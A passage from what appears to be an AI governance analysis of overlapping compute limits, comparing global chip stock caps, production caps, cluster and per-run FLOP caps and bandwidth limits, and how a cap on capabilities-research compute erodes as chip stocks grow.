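Other pairs of limits overlap. A limit on the world's stock of chips already implies a limit on production, because once the stock reached its ceiling, new chips could only replace broken ones. With a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents and 9% failing each year, that would allow about 4.8 million replacements a year. A separate production cap would add little, except that production is easier to check. National stock limits differ from a production cap because they divide the total among countries.

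A company limited to 75,000 H100s could not reach a cluster ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s unless it pooled its chips with another company. Similarly, if a strict bandwidth limit keeps pods of 128 H100s from training together, a per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP adds very little in buildings where inspectors enforce the bandwidth limit, though the cap would still make a run on hidden chips illegal.

Overlapping limits can be worth having if they fail for different reasons. Cluster limits and per-run caps are poor backups for each other because hidden chips and better algorithms defeat both. A production cap fails mainly when a country outside the agreement makes its own chips, and a chip factory is harder to hide than a cluster.

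Dean and Larsen's rule needs a hardware limit more than most rules do. A company that cut its capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% would be doing as much of that research as before within 15 months if its stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity recently has. The reduction would last if the company's stock stayed fixed.
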